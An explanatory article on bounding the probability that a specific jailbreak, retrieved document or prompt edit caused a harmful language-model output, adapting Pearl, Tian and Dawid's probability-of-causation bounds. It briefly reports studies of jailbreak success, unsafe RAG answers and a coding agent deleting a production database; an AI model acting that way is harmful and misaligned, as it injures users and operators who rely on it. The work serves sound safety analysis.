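# Bounding whether a specific prompt or edit caused a particular harmful output

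## What does it mean to say that an input caused a particular output?

Causal attribution, applied to a language model, means deciding whether a particular input was responsible for a particular output. The input may be a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's safety training), a web page that the system fetched, a fine-tune (a round of further training on chosen examples), or a change that an operator made to the system's instructions. The output is usually harmful, and the aim is to assign blame for it or prevent it from happening again. Statisticians, epidemiologists and courts have long studied the same problem with drugs and toxic exposures, such as whether a person who took a medicine and fell ill would have fallen ill without it. Their main tool is the probability of necessity (PN), also known as the probability of causation, which is the probability that the harm would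 not have occurred without the suspected cause, given that both the cause and the harm occurred. Nobody can observe the same event both with and without the cause, so data usually only narrow this probability to a range.

In an invented case, a household-advice assistant has a search tool. A user with a blocked drain prompts the assistant to answer as a gruff old plumber who never gives warnings. The search returns a forum post whose author recommends pouring bleach and an acid drain cleaner down the drain together, which produces chlorine gas. The assistant gives the same advice. The forum post and the plumber prompt are both suspected causes, but the logs contain only one run, and both were present in it.

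### Why one run says little about an input

A language model produces text by repeated random draws. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) describes how a neural network takes the prompt and the text so far and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A sampler draws one token according to those probabilities and appends it to the text, and the loop repeats until the sampler draws an end marker. A setting called temperature controls how often the sampler picks less likely tokens. The prompt and the draws together determine the output, but as Chatzi and colleagues point out, a finished output does not determine what the model would have produced from another prompt.

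The first sampled tokens can matter a great deal, since every later token depends on them. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) examined prompts that a model refuses when the sampler always takes the most likely token. It reports that at the very high temperature of 2, 43% of samples departed from the opening of that refusal within four tokens. About half of those no longer began with a recognisable refusal, and the rest refused in other words.

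Whether a model refuses or complies can also vary between runs of the same prompt. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open models, 20 times each, using four temperatures and five random seeds (the numbers that start the random draws). A separate model labeled each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. The label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model. Temperature changes explain some of this, but even at a fixed temperature of 1.0, the label changed across the five seeds for roughly 13% to 24% of requests. One request for harmful instructions drew 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 full ones. The models were small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, so these figures may not carry over to the largest commercial systems, though the variation itself follows from sampling.

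An input therefore has a harm rate. p1 is the share of fresh samples that are harmful with the suspected input in place, and p0 is the share when something else replaces it. Either rate can be measured even when it is tiny. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) computes guaranteed lower bounds on the chance of a harmful answer to a given prompt, even when that chance is extremely small.

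### Effects of causes and causes of effects

Comparing p1 with p0 shows whether the forum post raises the harm rate. Whether the post caused the answer in the log is a separate question. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) traces this distinction to John Stuart Mill and illustrates it with a lawsuit over Lipitor, a cholesterol drug that more than three thousand women blamed for their diabetes. In the paper's example, before a patient named Juanita starts taking the drug, she can compare her risk of diabetes with and without it. This is a question about the effects of causes, and good data on similar patients can in principle answer it. Once she has taken the drug and developed diabetes, both events are known, but it is still uncertain whether the drug caused her diabetes. This is a question about the causes of effects.

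Most experiments on AI systems study the effects of causes. In a careful recent example, *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) treated news reports of accidents with AI agents as causal claims. They rebuilt 96 incidents offline, each with a matched control that lacked only the reported cause. In one incident, a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted a customer's production database, reportedly because development work shared a database with the live site. Current models wiped the rebuilt production data in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions. Across all 96 incidents, the harm recurred in between 18% and 33% of sessions, depending on which of five models the agent used, and in at most 1% of control sessions.

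With a control rate that close to zero, the two problems are nearly the same, because hardly any of the harmful runs could have been harmful anyway. But the result concerns rebuilt environments and today's models. Wang and colleagues had no access to the companies' logs and filled in missing details with neutral defaults, so they showed what the hazard tends to do but could not rerun the original event.

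Problems arise when p0 is well above zero. Potential outcomes, the results that the same case would have under each condition, help explain why. Let X be 1 if the forum post was present and 0 if not, and let Y be 1 if the answer was harmful. For any run, Y₁ is the result it would have with the post and Y₀ is the result it would have without it. The log shows that Y₁ was 1, but it cannot show Y₀.

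Dawid, Humphreys and Musio (2019), in *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators*, imagine a medicine that raises the share of healthy schoolchildren from one third to two thirds, and ask whether the medicine is why Ann, who took it, is healthy. Suppose the forum post has the same figures, with p0 at one third and p1 at two thirds. Here are two possible breakdowns of 300 runs.

| What the post does in the run | Answer without the post | Answer with the post | Possibility A | Possibility B |
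|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns a safe answer harmful | safe | harmful | 100 runs | 200 runs |
| Turns a harmful answer safe | harmful | safe | 0 | 100 |
| Makes no difference | harmful | harmful | 100 | 0 |
| Makes no difference | safe | safe | 100 | 0 |

Under both possibilities, 200 of the 300 runs are harmful with the post and 100 without it, so measuring these rates cannot distinguish them, however many runs are tested. But the post made the difference in half of the harmful runs under A and in all of them under B. B could happen if a reply underneath the post warned of chlorine and the model picked up the warning in some runs.

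An experiment can give the same result whether an input was necessary for a particular output or made no difference to it. *Probabilities of causation* (Pearl, 1999) describes a gambler who bets heads on a fair coin and wins. Under either of two payout rules, the chance of winning is one half whichever side the gambler bets on, so an experiment would find no effect of the bet. If the bookmaker pays only for correct guesses, betting heads was certainly necessary for this win, because tails would have lost. If the bookmaker ignores the bet and pays whenever the coin lands heads, the bet made no difference.

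### Three probabilities of causation

Pearl defines three quantities on top of potential outcomes. In the drain case they are:

- Probability of necessity: PN = P(Y₀ = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1). The post was present and the answer was harmful; this is the chance that the answer would have been safe without it.
- Probability of sufficiency: PS = P(Y₁ = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0). The post was absent and the answer was safe; this is the chance that adding the post would have made it harmful.
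- Probability of necessity and sufficiency: PNS = P(Y₁ = 1, Y₀ = 0). This is the chance, over all runs, that the answer is harmful with the post and safe without it.

PN, PS and PNS are related, because a run that would be harmful with the post and safe without it must appear in the data either as harmful with the post or as safe without it: PNS = P(X = 1, Y = 1) × PN + P(X = 0, Y = 0) × PS.

PN is the measure that fits a lawsuit, because courts usually test factual causation by asking whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's act. In *Bostock v. Clayton Cty* (2020), an employment case, the U.S. Supreme Court told judges to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) calls PN a statistical formalization of this test. A civil claimant ordinarily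 has to show that causation is more probable than not, which means a PN above one half. In the table, possibility A gives a PN of exactly one half and possibility B gives a PN of one, so the same pair of harm rates is consistent with a claimant who narrowly fails to show causation and with one for whom causation is certain.

A harm can have several but-for causes. If the assistant would have passed on the dangerous advice only after seeing both the post and the plumber prompt, then each was necessary. The probabilities of necessity (PNs) of different inputs are therefore not shares of blame, and they can add up to well over 100%, as Luo and colleagues note.

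A developer deciding what to fix has more use for PS. Most of the assistant's runs have been safe so far, and the developer wants to know how many would turn harmful if such a post began to appear in search results. Pearl describes policy makers as having the same concern when they weigh what an exposure would do to people who are still healthy. PN and PS can differ greatly. Suppose that a jailbreak works once in a thousand attempts and that the harm never occurs without it. PN is 1 for the one success, but PS is only 0.001, provided that the jailbreak's presence was independent of the other factors affecting the output. Now suppose that every run with a certain document is harmful, but nine in ten would have been harmful without it. PS is 1 and PN is 0.1. Pearl's own example of low PS is a rifle shot from 1,000 metres, which seldom hits anyone but is plainly the cause of death when it does.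 He also warns against relying on necessity alone, because the oxygen in a room would then explain a fire. The assistant's search tool is like the oxygen, since the forum post would never have reached the model if the tool had been switched off.

All three definitions depend on something carrying over from the actual run to the imagined one. Pearl holds every background factor fixed, which for a language model would include the random draws, so Y₀ has a definite though unseen value. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, develop the alternative, in which the mechanism stays random even after every background factor is fixed. The outcome of the imagined run is then drawn anew, and if no hidden factor affects it, PN is 1 − p0. With the figures in the table, that is two thirds, between the values for A and B. We cannot tell from harm rates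 alone which conception is right. Watson and Beckers prove that without further restrictions both allow the same combinations of outcomes, so choosing one does not by itself narrow the range for PN.

### Without the input, compared with what?

Y₀ is undefined until we specify what replaces the input. Dawid and Musio ask whether Juanita's diabetes should be compared with what would have happened if she had taken no Lipitor, or if she had taken 40 mg a day instead of 80. In the drain case, the baseline could be no document, the next search result, or the same post without its one dangerous sentence. These baselines can give different answers. If the next search result contains the same bad advice, the post has a low PN against that baseline, even though the model took the advice from the post. The choice of baseline depends largely on whose conduct is in dispute. For the author of the post,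 the natural comparison is a post with safe advice, while for the operator it may be a search tool with a filter.

Even a small edit changes more than one thing. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model's answer changed in 14.9% of them. When they only paraphrased a sentence, the answer changed in 14.1%, a difference well within chance. An investigator who deletes the forum post and gets a safe answer should therefore be slow to conclude that the post's advice was to blame, since deleting a harmless post of the same length might also have produced a safe answer. The model may well have depended on the deleted text, but the deletion doesn't show which property of that text mattered. Wang and colleagues address this with a control that keeps whatever made the harmful action attractive and removes only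 the hazard. The Replit control, for example, still has tests to run, but they use a temporary database.

The outcome also needs a definition. A prompt fixes a probability distribution over whole output texts. *A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces* (2025) observes that causal questions about language models typically concern properties of the text, such as its topic or style, more than individual tokens. A harm criterion is the stated rule for which texts count, for instance "recommends combining bleach with an acid". If the criterion is so narrow that only the exact output meets it, almost everything counts as a cause, because even adding a comma to the prompt would probably have led the assistant to produce a different string of words. Dawid and Musio give an example of an outcome defined too broadly. If the outcome is death at any time, no exposure can be a but-for cause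 of it, because everyone dies eventually.

Realistic criteria fall between these extremes but can still give very different harm rates. One request in Larsen's study drew 8 full answers and 9 partial ones out of 20, so its harm rate is 40% if only full compliance counts and 85% if partial answers count too. Even under a fixed rubric, the result depends on the judge. On Llama 3.1 8B's answers, one judge model found label changes in 32% of the requests and another in 27.3%. An investigator who chooses the criterion after seeing the replays can change PN substantially with the same evidence.

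### From the output to the injury

Suppose the user follows the advice, breathes in the gas and ends up in hospital. There are now two causal links, one from the input to the output and another from the output to the injury. The but-for question for the first is whether the assistant would have given the advice without the post, and for the second, whether the user would have mixed the chemicals without the advice. PN as defined above, with a harmful answer as the outcome, covers only the first link. In court the argument is often about the second, because liability requires a but-for cause of the claimant's injury. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) notes that such injuries typically arise from a combination of human behaviour, system failures and poor oversight.

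Samples from the model provide evidence about the link from input to output, but the link from output to injury depends on what a person read, believed and did. The labelling instructions in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with an AI system, set a strict test for whether a user acted on the AI's influence. A user who reports sending an email that the AI wrote, and that it backfired, meets the test, but a user who mentions a terrible decision last week without saying the AI played a part in it does not.

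If the post could reach the user only through the answer, the post caused the injury only if it caused the answer and the answer caused the injury. Dawid, Humphreys and Musio prove more generally that, in a chain of yes-or-no steps, the first step affects the last exactly when every step affects the next. The answer is not the only route if the assistant displayed a link to the forum and the user read the post there. The post could then have caused the injury whatever the assistant wrote.

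## Why can the probability of causation only be bounded?

The rates of one third and two thirds in the drain example come from a trial that Dawid and colleagues imagined, in which a medicine makes more schoolchildren healthy. Ann took the medicine and is healthy. The chance that it helped her depends on which possibility in the drain table is true. If the medicine never makes a child ill (possibility A), the chance is one in two. If it makes one child in three ill (possibility B), it certainly helped her.

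Many populations between these two also fit the trial, so the probability for Ann could be anything from one half to one.

### Where the range comes from

Each case has a result with the exposure, Y₁, and a result without it, Y₀. Each result is 1 if the outcome (such as Ann's good health or a harmful answer) occurs and 0 if it doesn't, so there are four types of case, as in the drain table. Let q be the share of cases in which the outcome occurs only with the exposure.

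| | Y₁ = 0 | Y₁ = 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y₀ = 0 | 1 − p0 − q | q | 1 − p0 |
| Y₀ = 1 | p0 − p1 + q | p1 − q | p0 |
| Total | 1 − p1 | p1 | 1 |

A trial measures the totals, p1 in the treated group and p0 in the untreated group. But each child belongs to only one group, so the trial never gives both results for the same child and cannot fill in the four inner cells. If q were known, the other three cells could be found by subtracting from the totals.

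Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017), in *The Probability of Causation*, work this out for a different Ann, who took aspirin for a headache and recovered. In their imagined trial, 30% of patients recover with aspirin and 12% without it. The four cells are then q, 0.30 − q, 0.88 − q and q − 0.18. No cell can be negative, so q lies between 0.18 and 0.30. Ann took aspirin and recovered, so she is in the column that adds up to 0.30. The probability that the aspirin cured her is therefore q divided by 0.30, which is between 0.6 and 1.

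The general argument is the same. Each cell must be zero or more, which gives four conditions:

- q ≥ 0
- q ≤ p1
- q ≤ 1 − p0
- q ≥ p1 − p0

Together they mean that max(0, p1 − p0) ≤ q ≤ min(p1, 1 − p0).

The step from q to the probability of necessity (PN) requires exogeneity, the condition that whether the exposure was present is unrelated to the other factors that affect the outcome. PN concerns only exposed cases in which the outcome occurred. Nobody can observe how often the exposed cases would have had the outcome without the exposure, but under exogeneity that rate is p0, the same as in the unexposed cases. We can therefore draw up the table for the exposed cases alone, with the same totals. The outcome occurred in a share p1 of them, and in a share q it would not have occurred without the exposure, so PN = q / p1. Dividing the limits on q by p1 gives:

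max(0, 1 − p0/p1) ≤ PN ≤ min(1, (1 − p0)/p1)

The epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland first derived these bounds. Jin Tian and Judea Pearl showed in *Probabilities of Causation: Bounds and Identification* (2000) that the bounds are sharp, meaning that nobody can narrow them without further assumptions or other kinds of data. Every value inside the range is the PN of some population with exactly the observed rates.

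For the gambler who bets on a fair coin, p0 and p1 are both one half, and the formula gives the widest possible range, 0 to 1. When p1 is at least as large as p0, the width of the range is the smaller of p0 and 1 − p1, divided by p1. The range is therefore a single value if the outcome never occurs without the exposure, in which case PN is 1, or if it always occurs with the exposure, in which case PN is 1 − p0.

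### Monotonicity and a relative risk of 2

The lower limit describes a population in which the exposure never prevents the outcome. This assumption is called monotonicity, and epidemiologists also call it "no prevention". It empties the cell for cases that have the outcome only without the exposure, so p0 − p1 + q = 0. Then q equals p1 − p0, and PN is no longer a range:

PN = 1 − p0/p1 = 1 − 1/RR

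RR is the relative risk, p1 divided by p0. Without monotonicity, PN can only be higher than it would be with it. If the exposure protects some people, it must harm an equal number of additional people to leave the totals unchanged, and each additional person harmed adds to the share of outcomes that the exposure caused.

Epidemiologists often report 1 − 1/RR under names such as "attributable fraction". Tian and Pearl call these names misnomers because the formula only compares two frequencies. It measures how much of the outcome is attributable to the exposure only if exogeneity and monotonicity both hold. Tian and Pearl complain that researchers rarely state either assumption.

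A relative risk of 2 gives 1 − 1/2, or one half. A relative risk of 3 gives two thirds, and 10 gives nine tenths. Under exogeneity, these are also the lowest possible values of PN without monotonicity, so a relative risk above 2 always means that the exposure more likely than not caused the outcome. Some judges have applied a threshold of 2 based on this arithmetic.

The probability of causation can still be above one half when the relative risk is below 2. Suppose that 15 in 100 people fall ill if exposed and 10 in 100 if not, a relative risk of 1.5. Here are three populations of 100 people that fit these rates.

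| Ill only with the exposure | Ill only without it | Ill either way | PN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 5/15, or 33% |
| 8 | 3 | 7 | 8/15, or 53% |
| 15 | 10 | 0 | 15/15, or 100% |

If the exposure protects just 3 people in 100, PN is already above one half. So a defendant who cites a relative risk of 1.5 to argue that the exposure probably did not cause the illness is assuming that it protects almost nobody. That assumption may be reasonable for asbestos, but it needs evidence beyond the two illness rates.

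For common outcomes, the upper limit can be low enough to answer the question. It falls below 1 when p0 and p1 add up to more than 1. If 90% of people have the outcome with the exposure and 60% have it without, the relative risk is again 1.5, but PN lies between 0.33 and 0.44, so the exposure probably was not necessary, whatever we assume about prevention. The relative risk alone therefore doesn't determine the range, and anyone who reports it should report both rates.

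Assumptions weaker than monotonicity also help. *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes* (2026) studies the same problem for outcomes measured on a scale, where PN depends on a single number that describes how closely the results with and without the exposure are associated. Assuming only that the association is positive can narrow the range substantially. In the yes-or-no table, a positive association means that people who would recover without aspirin are more likely than others to recover with it, which seems plausible for headaches. PN is then at most 1 − p0, which lowers the upper limit from 1 to 0.88 for the aspirin and to two thirds for the schoolchildren's medicine. If the two results are independent, PN is exactly 1 − p0, the value that Watson and Beckers obtain when they draw a new outcome for the imagined run.

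So far we have treated p0 and p1 as known exactly, but in practice they are estimated from samples, so the limits are uncertain too. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (Dawid, Musio and Fienberg, 2013) discusses benfluorex, a diabetes drug that French authorities withdrew after researchers linked it to heart valve disease. A study of more than a million diabetic patients found a relative risk of 3.1, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.4 to 4.0. If that figure were purely causal, PN would be at least 0.68, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.58 to 0.75 for this lower limit. But the study adjusted only crudely for other differences between the patients, so the true limit could lie outside that interval.

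### When the exposure was not random

Exogeneity is a strong assumption, even when the figures come from a perfect randomised trial. Randomisation ensures that the patients in the two arms are comparable, but Ann decided for herself whether to take aspirin. Dawid and colleagues point out that an onlooker might infer from her decision that the headache was a bad one. Her chances of recovery would then be lower than the trial average, with or without aspirin. Ann already knows how bad her headache is, so she learns nothing new about it from her decision. The same trial can therefore justify a range for Ann but not for the onlooker.

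Applying trial figures to one person requires three conditions. First, among trial patients who share the person's known characteristics, those who received the treatment must be comparable with those who did not. Second, the known characteristics must be detailed enough that the person's decision to take the treatment reveals nothing more about how they would respond. Third, the person must respond in the same way as the trial patients who share those characteristics. A good trial ensures only the first condition.

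The forum post could fail the second condition. If the search tool mostly returns it to users who ask for the strongest possible drain cleaner, its presence is a sign that the request was risky from the start.

Without exogeneity, an experiment on its own says nothing about PN, and neither do observations of people who chose for themselves. The range is 0 to 1 in both cases. The experiment averages over everyone, and the people who choose the exposure may be unusual. The observations show what happened to those people but not what would have happened to them otherwise. Tian and Pearl showed that the two kinds of data together can still narrow the range:

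Lower limit: max(0, [P(Y = 1) − P(Y₀ = 1)] / P(X = 1, Y = 1))

Upper limit: min(1, [P(Y₀ = 0) − P(X = 0, Y = 0)] / P(X = 1, Y = 1))

The terms are:

- P(Y = 1) is the share of the observed population that had the outcome, with or without the exposure.
- P(Y₀ = 1) is the share that would have the outcome if nobody had the exposure, and P(Y₀ = 0) is the rest. Both come from the control group of the experiment.
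- P(X = 1, Y = 1) is the share of the observed population that had both the exposure and the outcome. The person whose case is in dispute belongs to this group.
- P(X = 0, Y = 0) is the share that had neither.

Neither formula uses the experiment's treated group, because everyone in the disputed group was exposed and their results under exposure are already known.

The lower limit follows from counting people. A share P(Y₀ = 1) of the population would have the outcome without the exposure. This share includes the unexposed people who had the outcome, P(X = 0, Y = 1). The exposed people who had the outcome and would have had it anyway therefore make up at most P(Y₀ = 1) − P(X = 0, Y = 1). The exposure caused the outcome in all the other exposed people who had it. Their share is at least P(X = 1, Y = 1) minus this maximum, which simplifies to P(Y = 1) − P(Y₀ = 1). Dividing by P(X = 1, Y = 1)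 gives the lower limit.

The upper limit works similarly. The people who would escape the outcome without the exposure include everyone who was unexposed and escaped it. At most the rest, a share P(Y₀ = 0) − P(X = 0, Y = 0) of the population, had the outcome because of the exposure.

Tian and Pearl found the limits by linear programming, a method for finding the largest and smallest values of a quantity under linear constraints. The exposure, Y₀ and Y₁ each have two possible values, which makes eight types of person. The shares of these types must add up to 1 and reproduce all the measured frequencies, and a computer program searched for the highest and lowest PN under those constraints. *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (2026) reports that Ang Li and Pearl later proved the bounds analytically, and itself proves that more general bounds, for exposures and outcomes with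 more than two values, are also sharp.

The table below adapts Tian and Pearl's summary of what each combination of assumptions and data can show about PN.

| Assumptions | Experiment only | Observations only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exogeneity and monotonicity | exact value | exact value | exact value |
| Exogeneity only | range | range | range |
| Monotonicity only | nothing | nothing | exact value |
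| Neither | nothing | nothing | range |

### A drug that seems almost harmless

Tian and Pearl illustrate the combined bounds with an invented lawsuit. Mr. A died after taking a drug to relieve a symptom of his disease, and the lawsuit claims that the drug killed him. In the manufacturer's experiment, the drug barely affected the death rate. In a survey of patients who chose for themselves whether to take the drug, those who took it died far less often than those who did not.

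| | Experiment: drug | Experiment: no drug | Survey: took the drug | Survey: did not take it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Died | 16 | 14 | 2 | 28 |
| Survived | 984 | 986 | 998 | 972 |

Neither data set looks promising for the claimant. If we ignore Mr. A's choice and apply the simple formula to the experiment, the lower limit on PN is 1 − 14/16, or 0.125. In the survey, the drug seems to protect people.

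But the combined bounds give a PN of exactly 1. In the survey, 30 of 2,000 patients died, so P(Y = 1) is 0.015. The experimental estimate of P(Y₀ = 1) is 0.014. Two of the 2,000 took the drug and died, so P(X = 1, Y = 1) is 0.001. The lower limit is (0.015 − 0.014)/0.001, which is 1. The expression for the upper limit gives (0.986 − 0.486)/0.001, or 500, but a probability can't exceed 1, so the upper limit is also 1.

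Counting people explains the result. According to the experiment, 14 in 1,000 patients die without the drug, so 28 of the 2,000 people in the survey would have died if none had taken it. But 28 people in the survey did die without taking it, which accounts for all of these deaths. Nobody who took the drug would therefore have died without it, so the drug must have killed both of the users who died. Tian and Pearl explain this by supposing that terminally ill patients avoid the drug. It looks safe in the survey because the people who choose it would otherwise have survived.

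Dawid, Musio and Murtas construct an example of the same effect with aspirin. Suppose a survey finds that 12% of all headache sufferers took no aspirin and recovered. In the trial, 12% recover without aspirin. The group in the survey already accounts for that full 12%, so no one who took aspirin would have recovered without it. The lower limit on the probability of causation therefore rises from 0.6 to 1.

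The same data are much less informative about the probability of sufficiency (PS). Mr. B has the disease, has not taken the drug and is alive, and he wants to know whether it would kill him. The experiment implies that 32 of the 2,000 patients would die if they all took the drug. Two of these are the users who died, so the other 30 are among the people who avoided it. These 30 may include none, some or all of the 28 who died without the drug, so between 2 and 30 of the 972 survivors would die if they took it. PS therefore lies between 0.2% and 3.1%, and is 0.2% if the drug never prevents a death.

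Tian and Pearl say they contrived the figures, and the certainty depends on the exact number of deaths in the experiment's control group. If one more person per thousand had died, P(Y₀ = 1) would be 0.015 and the lower limit would fall from 1 to 0. If one fewer had died, the formula would give a lower limit of 2, which is impossible for a probability and would mean the two data sets are inconsistent. In a real control group of 1,000 people, chance alone would typically shift the number of deaths by three or four.

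The calculation also assumes that exactly half of all patients take the drug, which a survey that deliberately recruited 1,000 users and 1,000 non-users could not establish. If 52% of patients took the drug and the death rates stayed the same, the lower limit would be 0.46, which on its own would not let the claimant show that causation is more probable than not. The formula divides by the share of people who had both the exposure and the outcome, so when that share is small, small errors in the other terms cause large errors in the limit. *General sample size analysis for probabilities of causation* (2026) addresses how much data such estimates need.

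Both data sets must also describe the same population. Tian and Pearl justify combining them by arguing that the death rate without the drug is a property of the population, so it must be the same in the experiment and the survey if researchers sampled both properly. But trials often exclude the sickest patients. In this example, leaving out terminal patients would lower the death rate in the control group and could make the drug look deadlier for the patients who chose it than it was.

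Comparing the two data sets does allow a partial test of monotonicity, the assumption that the drug never prevents death. If the assumption holds, the death rate in the survey as a whole must lie between the experimental rates without and with the drug. The survey rate of 0.015 does lie between the experimental rates of 0.014 and 0.016. A rate outside that interval would mean that the drug saves some patients or that the two samples come from different populations. Monotonicity could still be false here, because a drug that saves some patients can produce the same figures.

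### Is there a true value inside the range?

The manufacturer in the invented lawsuit also objects that any claim about what would have happened to the dead patients is metaphysical. The statistician Philip Dawid has pressed a serious version of this objection for more than two decades. No data can directly test an assumption about how Y₀ and Y₁ are related, even though the probability of causation may depend on it. Dawid (2014), in *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective*, shows that models can make identical predictions about everything observable whatever correlation they assume between the two potential results. This does no harm when deciding whether to take an aspirin, because the decision depends only on the chance of recovery with and without it. Dawid therefore prefers to leave counterfactuals out of such problems entirely.

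He accepts that they are unavoidable when someone asks what caused an outcome that has already occurred. But Dawid and colleagues conclude that such a question "simply might not have a well-determined answer". They illustrate this using Bayesian statistics, in which an analyst assigns a probability to each possible state of the world and updates it as data arrive. Suppose two analysts begin with different beliefs about q. As the trial grows, they will come to agree on p0 and p1. But for any given pair of rates, each analyst's beliefs about q don't change, because the trial contains no information about q beyond the totals, so they could study a million patients and still disagree about Ann. A single figure for PN may therefore reflect little more than the assumptions of the person who calculated it.

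In *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference* (2000), Pearl replied to Dawid that counterfactuals are ordinary scientific predictions in another form. Ohm's law states that voltage equals current times resistance, so we can use it to calculate what the voltage across a resistor would have been at a different current. No one considers the law metaphysical because we can't pass two currents through the resistor at once.

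Dawid had also called it fatalistic to suppose that each patient has a fixed response to treatment and another to no treatment. Pearl attributes these fixed responses to the complete set of conditions, including everything about the patient's body, mind and surroundings that could affect the outcome before or after the treatment. Each set of conditions puts the patient in one of the table's four cells, and the probabilities in the cells express our ignorance of which conditions held.

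On this view, a PN strictly between 0 and 1 describes a group of similar cases, and it changes as we learn more about the individual. The statisticians David Freedman and Philip Stark argued that a court should consider only people who share the claimant's characteristics. Tian and Pearl reply that, taken to the extreme, this requires describing the claimant in so much detail that PN becomes either 0 or 1. They read "more probable than not" as an instruction to use the most specific features for which reliable data exist.

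Pearl's most practical argument is that a claim about the past can be tested on later cases. If aspirin cured Ann's last headache, it should help with her next one. Researchers could follow many people through repeated headaches and check whether those who recovered after taking aspirin are more likely than average to benefit from it the next time. Pearl also argues, against Dawid, that a mistaken assumption about counterfactuals is harmless if the assumption makes no practical difference, and that otherwise its consequences offer a way to test it.

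The repeated test works for headaches only if people respond similarly each time, as Pearl acknowledges. It cannot be carried out on Mr. A, because he can die only once. His case also exposes a gap in the dilemma. The value of PN has a practical consequence, since it determines whether the manufacturer pays, but nothing that happens after the judgment will show whether Mr. A would have lived. For single events like this, Dawid's warning is more persuasive, though Pearl's argument does show that the question is meaningful and that data about similar cases can rule out some answers.

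Pearl (2022), in *Causation and decision*, objects that a theory without counterfactuals cannot express a probability of causation. Dawid (2022), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, replies that Pearl has misunderstood his proposals. This disagreement has not affected the bounds. Dawid and colleagues derive the same bounds under exogeneity as Tian and Pearl, and both sides accept that frequencies alone cannot narrow them further.

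## What do the bounds say about a jailbreak or a retrieved document?

An investigator who still has the original system can measure p1 and p0 for the exact request in dispute by running it thousands of times with the suspected document in the prompt and thousands of times without it. This is impossible with a patient, who cannot repeat the same month without the drug.

Such a test also removes confounding, because the request is the same in both arms and the investigator decides when the document is present. The only other variation comes from the sampler's random draws, which don't depend on the document. Exogeneity therefore holds, and the simple bounds apply:

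max(0, 1 − p0/p1) ≤ PN ≤ min(1, (1 − p0)/p1)

The probability of necessity (PN) usually remains a range, since the test still measures only these two rates.

Rates from logs are less reliable than rates from a test. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which adds search results to a model's prompt, by putting 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models with and without five paragraphs from Wikipedia. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 31.5% of the questions when at least one paragraph was unsafe, and to 7.9% when all five were safe. These figures are not a fair estimate of p1 and p0 for an unsafe paragraph, because most of the unsafe paragraphs concerned malware and the two groups therefore contain different questions. In the fair comparison, which uses the same questions with and without paragraphs, Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers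 to 9.2% with paragraphs and 0.3% without.

The system under test must also match the one that produced the harm. Anthropic found that the safety instructions in its website's system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) improved how its model Claude Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests. An investigator who sampled the model without those instructions would probably overestimate p0 for the website. The sampling temperature must match too. In an example from Nazeri and colleagues, the same prompt produced no harmful samples at 0.7 and four at 1.0.

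### Three worked cases

The rates in this table are invented, and the ranges come from putting them into the formula.

| Case | p1 | p0 | Relative risk | Range for PN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak obtains an answer that the model almost never gives to a plain request | 0.40 | 0.002 | 200 | 0.995 to 1 |
| A retrieved document makes bad advice somewhat more common | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.5 | 0.33 to 1 |
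| A retrieved document reaches a model that usually gives the bad advice anyway | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 0.33 to 0.44 |

In the jailbreak case, 400 of every 1,000 runs are harmful with the jailbreak, and 2 would be harmful without it. Even if both of those are among the 400, the jailbreak was necessary for the other 398, which is 99.5% of the harmful runs. Assumptions about how the results with and without the jailbreak are related could raise this share by at most 0.5 percentage points.

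In the second case, the bounds don't settle whether the document was more likely than not a but-for cause. Of the 300 harmful runs in 1,000, as many as 200 might have been harmful without the document, in which case it caused only 100. But the document might also have prevented harm in 200 other runs that would otherwise have been harmful, in which case it caused all 300. PN is 0.33 under monotonicity and 1 − p0, or 0.80, if the imagined run uses fresh random draws, so the two assumptions give opposite answers.

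The third case has the same rates as the earlier example of a common outcome. The document was necessary for at most 400 of every 900 harmful runs, which again counts against the claim. A developer should still remove the document, because the probability of sufficiency (PS) is at least 0.75. This means that at least three quarters of the runs that would be safe without the document become harmful with it.

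The bounds for real models vary as widely as in these cases. The rates An and colleagues measured for Llama-3-8B imply that PN is at least 0.97 for an unsafe answer given with retrieved paragraphs. Zephyr, a model with its alignment training removed, gave unsafe answers about 39% of the time with or without retrieved paragraphs, so PN could be almost anything from 0 to 1.

A retrieved document can be necessary for a harmful output even if it contains nothing harmful. For about 82% of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers, all the retrieved paragraphs were safe. An and colleagues found that models sometimes used harmless information harmfully, for instance by turning a document about police GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. Models also added dangerous details from their own knowledge, even when told to use only the documents.

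### How the baseline changes the answer

Suppose the jailbreak in the first case still works 40% of the time. Here are four things the user might have done instead, again with invented rates.

| Baseline | p0 | Range for PN |
|---|---|---|
| The user sends no prompt | 0 | 1 |
| The user makes the plain request once | 0.002 | 0.995 to 1 |
| The user makes the plain request up to 20 times | 0.04 | 0.90 to 1 |
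| The user tries up to 20 other wordings, each with a 5% chance | 0.64 | 0 to 0.90 |

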